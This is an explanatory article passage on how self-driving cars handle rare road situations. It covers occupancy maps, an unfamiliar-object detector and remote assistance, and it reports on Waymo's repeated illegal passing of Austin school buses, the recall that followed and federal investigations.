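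*Log-odds* are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that a cell is occupied to the chance that it is empty, and *p* is the probability of occupancy based on the latest measurement alone. If a cell starts at 50% and three independent returns each give 70%, its probability of being occupied rises to about 93%. A pulse that passes through the cell lowers that probability. The planner avoids cells that are probably occupied.

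This calculation works well for an overturned truck because it does not depend on whether the wheels point down or sideways. It also covers a ladder that extends beyond the box a detector has drawn around a pedestrian.

The car still has to register the obstacle early enough to stop. At 110 km/h, the reported speed of the Tesla in Taiwan, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 82 metres to stop. At 40 km/h it needs about 14. Lidar beams spaced 0.2 degrees apart are nearly 30 centimetres apart at 82 metres. At that distance, a truck 2.5 metres wide lying on its side would return eight or nine rows of points, while a tyre lying flat might return one or none.

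Radar also detects objects without naming them, and it works in fog and darkness, but it may confuse objects in the lane with those beside it, as Tesla's radar may have done in Taiwan. A network can fill in a similar map from camera images if it learns to predict which cells are occupied, using lidar measurements as the correct answers. No annotator has to name the objects, which reduces the problem of training coverage, but the network still learns from examples and could miss a truck whose white roof looks like empty sky.

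An occupancy map is less useful for predicting movement. A person in a banana costume standing at the kerb occupies about as much space as a litter bin, and neither is moving, but a careful driver would slow down for the person, who might step out. Some systems estimate the speed of each occupied cell, which helps only once the person starts walking. Uber's fatal crash in Tempe showed the danger of assuming that an unidentified object will stay where it is. A car could treat every unidentified object of human size as a possible pedestrian, but it would then slow down for many litter bins too.

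Occupancy does not help with signs. A worker's hand-held sign takes up the same space whether it shows "stop" or "slow", and a stop sign printed on a T-shirt registers only as part of the person wearing it.

Ilyas and colleagues tried to give camera-based detectors a catch-all class for unfamiliar objects. A detector trained on ordinary classes learns to treat everything else as background, so it may produce no box for a strange object and no warning that it missed one. They used an image generator to paint 90 kinds of unusual object, such as penguins, into real street scenes, and trained detectors to put all of them in one extra class. One of these detectors produced the following results on real pictures:

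| Test set | Objects found | Objects missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 474 | 83 | 471 |
| LostAndFound | 1,245 | 683 | 2,565 |
| RoadAnomaly | 419 | 312 | 1,222 |

The extra class helped a great deal, since a detector trained only on the ordinary classes found 142 of the 557 objects in RoadObstacle. The class also seems to cover more than the objects painted into the training scenes. When the researchers removed from those scenes 20 kinds of object that also occurred in the tests, average precision fell by at most 1.5 percentage points for one detector, but by 3.6 points for another on LostAndFound.

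The false alarms are a serious drawback, since even on RoadObstacle about half the detections were wrong. A car that braked for all of them would endanger the traffic behind it. Developers can require an object to appear in several successive frames or in the lidar data as well, but each check takes time and may discard a real object. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking was partly a check of this kind.

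### Slowing down and asking for help

Drivers also slow down when something looks odd, which is a more general protection. Koopman once came across a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, with room to drive between them. The dog was standing on its hind legs, so he knew something was wrong and slowed down before he worked out that it was straining against a leash he could not see.

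Robotaxi companies employ people who can provide some of this judgement from a distance. A *remote assistant* looks at the car's camera images and answers a question or suggests a route. Koopman considers robotaxis unviable for general use without such help, and gives four conditions for it to work:

1. **The car must know when to ask.** An over-confident car that labels a costumed pedestrian as a bush has no reason to call anyone.
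2. **The assistant must understand the situation.** This may require looking at what happened before the call, such as a "road closed" sign the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier.
3. **The assistant must have enough time and control.** Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds, and company rules may forbid the assistant to move the car.
4. **The company must keep dangerous mistakes rare.** The car often cannot tell that an answer is wrong, so assistants need training, qualifications and monitoring.

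*Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026), a set of talk slides, adds that the car must first reduce the danger, for example by slowing down, and must have a reliable connection. Remote help is therefore useful for an overturned truck once the car has stopped behind it, but not for a costumed pedestrian who steps out two seconds before impact.

Demand for help can also rise suddenly. If 4,000 cars each needed help once every two hours, and each request took a minute to handle, about 33 assistants would be busy on average. If a power cut switched off a city's traffic lights and every car needed help within the same ten minutes, the company would need about 400 assistants.

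Koopman says companies present remote assistants as advisers with no safety role. The standard industry definition partly supports this, since it covers only information or advice that a remote person gives to a driverless vehicle. Koopman replies that anyone whose answer changes what the car does has a role in its safety. An assistant who wrongly tells a car that a red light is green creates a danger, even if the answer is called advice. He also objects that a machine can't be accountable for its decision, unlike a person who asks a friend for advice.

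### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that shows its stop signals, and to remain stopped. The bus flashes red lights and swings out stop signs on hinged arms while children get on or off. This makes a familiar vehicle look less familiar, but Waymo's trouble with such buses seems to have had more to do with what the signs meant. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin school district, said that the cars treated a bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all. A car that stops and then drives on when the way is clear, as it may at an ordinary stop sign, can put a child in danger beside a school bus.

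Waymo told the district on 5 November 2025 that software updates had resolved the problem. By 20 November, the district had recorded five more violations, bringing the total to 19 since the start of the school year, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). The district's lawyers demanded that Waymo stop driving during school travel hours. Waymo refused. It had updated the software again on 17 November and believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles for the update it had already installed.

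In early December, the district also tried to help with data by providing a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the total had reached 24.

This is weak evidence that more training data cannot fix the problem. Four hours in a parking lot produces little variety, and the later violations may have happened before Waymo used the recordings. Waymo told Fox 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*) that it was still reviewing what it had learned from the session and had seen "material improvement" in its cars' performance. The episode does show that a failure can continue after a company announces a fix, even with school buses, which are easy to find, film and test.

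On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car approaching a stopped bus in clear daylight was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

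Here the car had detected that it was uncertain, stopped and reached someone with the authority to answer, but the assistant's mistake made these precautions ineffective. The preliminary report does not explain the mistake, so it is unclear whether the images were poor, the assistant was hurried or the other passing cars were misleading. The car could probably have waited safely. Waymo could require its cars to stay stopped while their software still detects a possible stop arm, whatever the assistant answers, though this would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic behind a parked bus.

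Remote assistants also have duties that don't involve such judgement. After a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica the same month, an assistant called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child had minor injuries.

Observers also disagree about whether Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers around school buses. Koopman's rough estimate, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, is that they committed perhaps ten times as many violations as human drivers would have. Human drivers commit most of Austin's violations, as School Bus Fleet points out, but they also account for most of the traffic. The district now records a little over 7,000 violations a year, or about 3,500 in half a school year, and Waymo's 24 are about 0.7% of that. Its cars did worse than average if they made up less than 0.7% of the vehicles that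 met a stopped bus, which seems likely for a robotaxi fleet in a large city.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). Later changes may have succeeded, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

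### Can developers train the tail away?

Koopman does not expect developers to solve the long-tail problem through training in the foreseeable future, because there are so many rare cases and the world keeps changing. He expects generated training data to help but not to be enough. In his view, companies have already conceded that training won't solve the problem by relying on remote assistants. Even Mobileye does not try to train for one-off combinations.

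Ed Olson, who heads the self-driving company May Mobility, agrees that collecting every case does not work but is more hopeful about reasoning as an alternative. He told Tech Brew that a 16-year-old with a few hours of instruction can reason through new situations, and that cars that reason about how people behave should need much less data. He thinks general-purpose vision software already does "a pretty good job" with odd sights, such as someone carrying a disco ball down the street, but that unusual human behaviour is harder.

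Other companies put more weight on larger models and better data. Kannan (2026), in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, writes for the robotaxi company Motional that vision-language-action models and end-to-end training show "immense promise" and could give cars more common sense. Motional's chief executive, Laura Major, has said that less than 1% of the data its fleet collects is useful, so the company built software to find the useful data automatically. Developers also use simulation to practise situations their cars have never recorded.

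The tests by Theodoridis and colleagues give each side some support. Models that were supposed to handle rare situations drove into ordinary pedestrians, so web training alone was not enough. Yet brief extra training taught one of them to brake for animals it had not been trained to avoid. The researchers argue that unusual situations are endless but the behaviours they call for, such as emergency braking, are few enough to teach directly. This argument works well for costumes and overturned trucks, where the car mainly has to avoid a collision, but it is weaker for a hand-held stop sign or a school bus, where the right behaviour depends on what the object means.

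Koopman's point about remote assistants shows that companies need people now, but not that they always will. Waymo's low crash rates fit either view, because they include whatever help its assistants gave. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how often their cars ask for help per mile, how often the assistants' answers are wrong, and how both figures change when a fleet enters a new city. If larger models are learning to handle rare cases, newer fleets should need less help when they enter a city than earlier fleets did, without making more mistakes.
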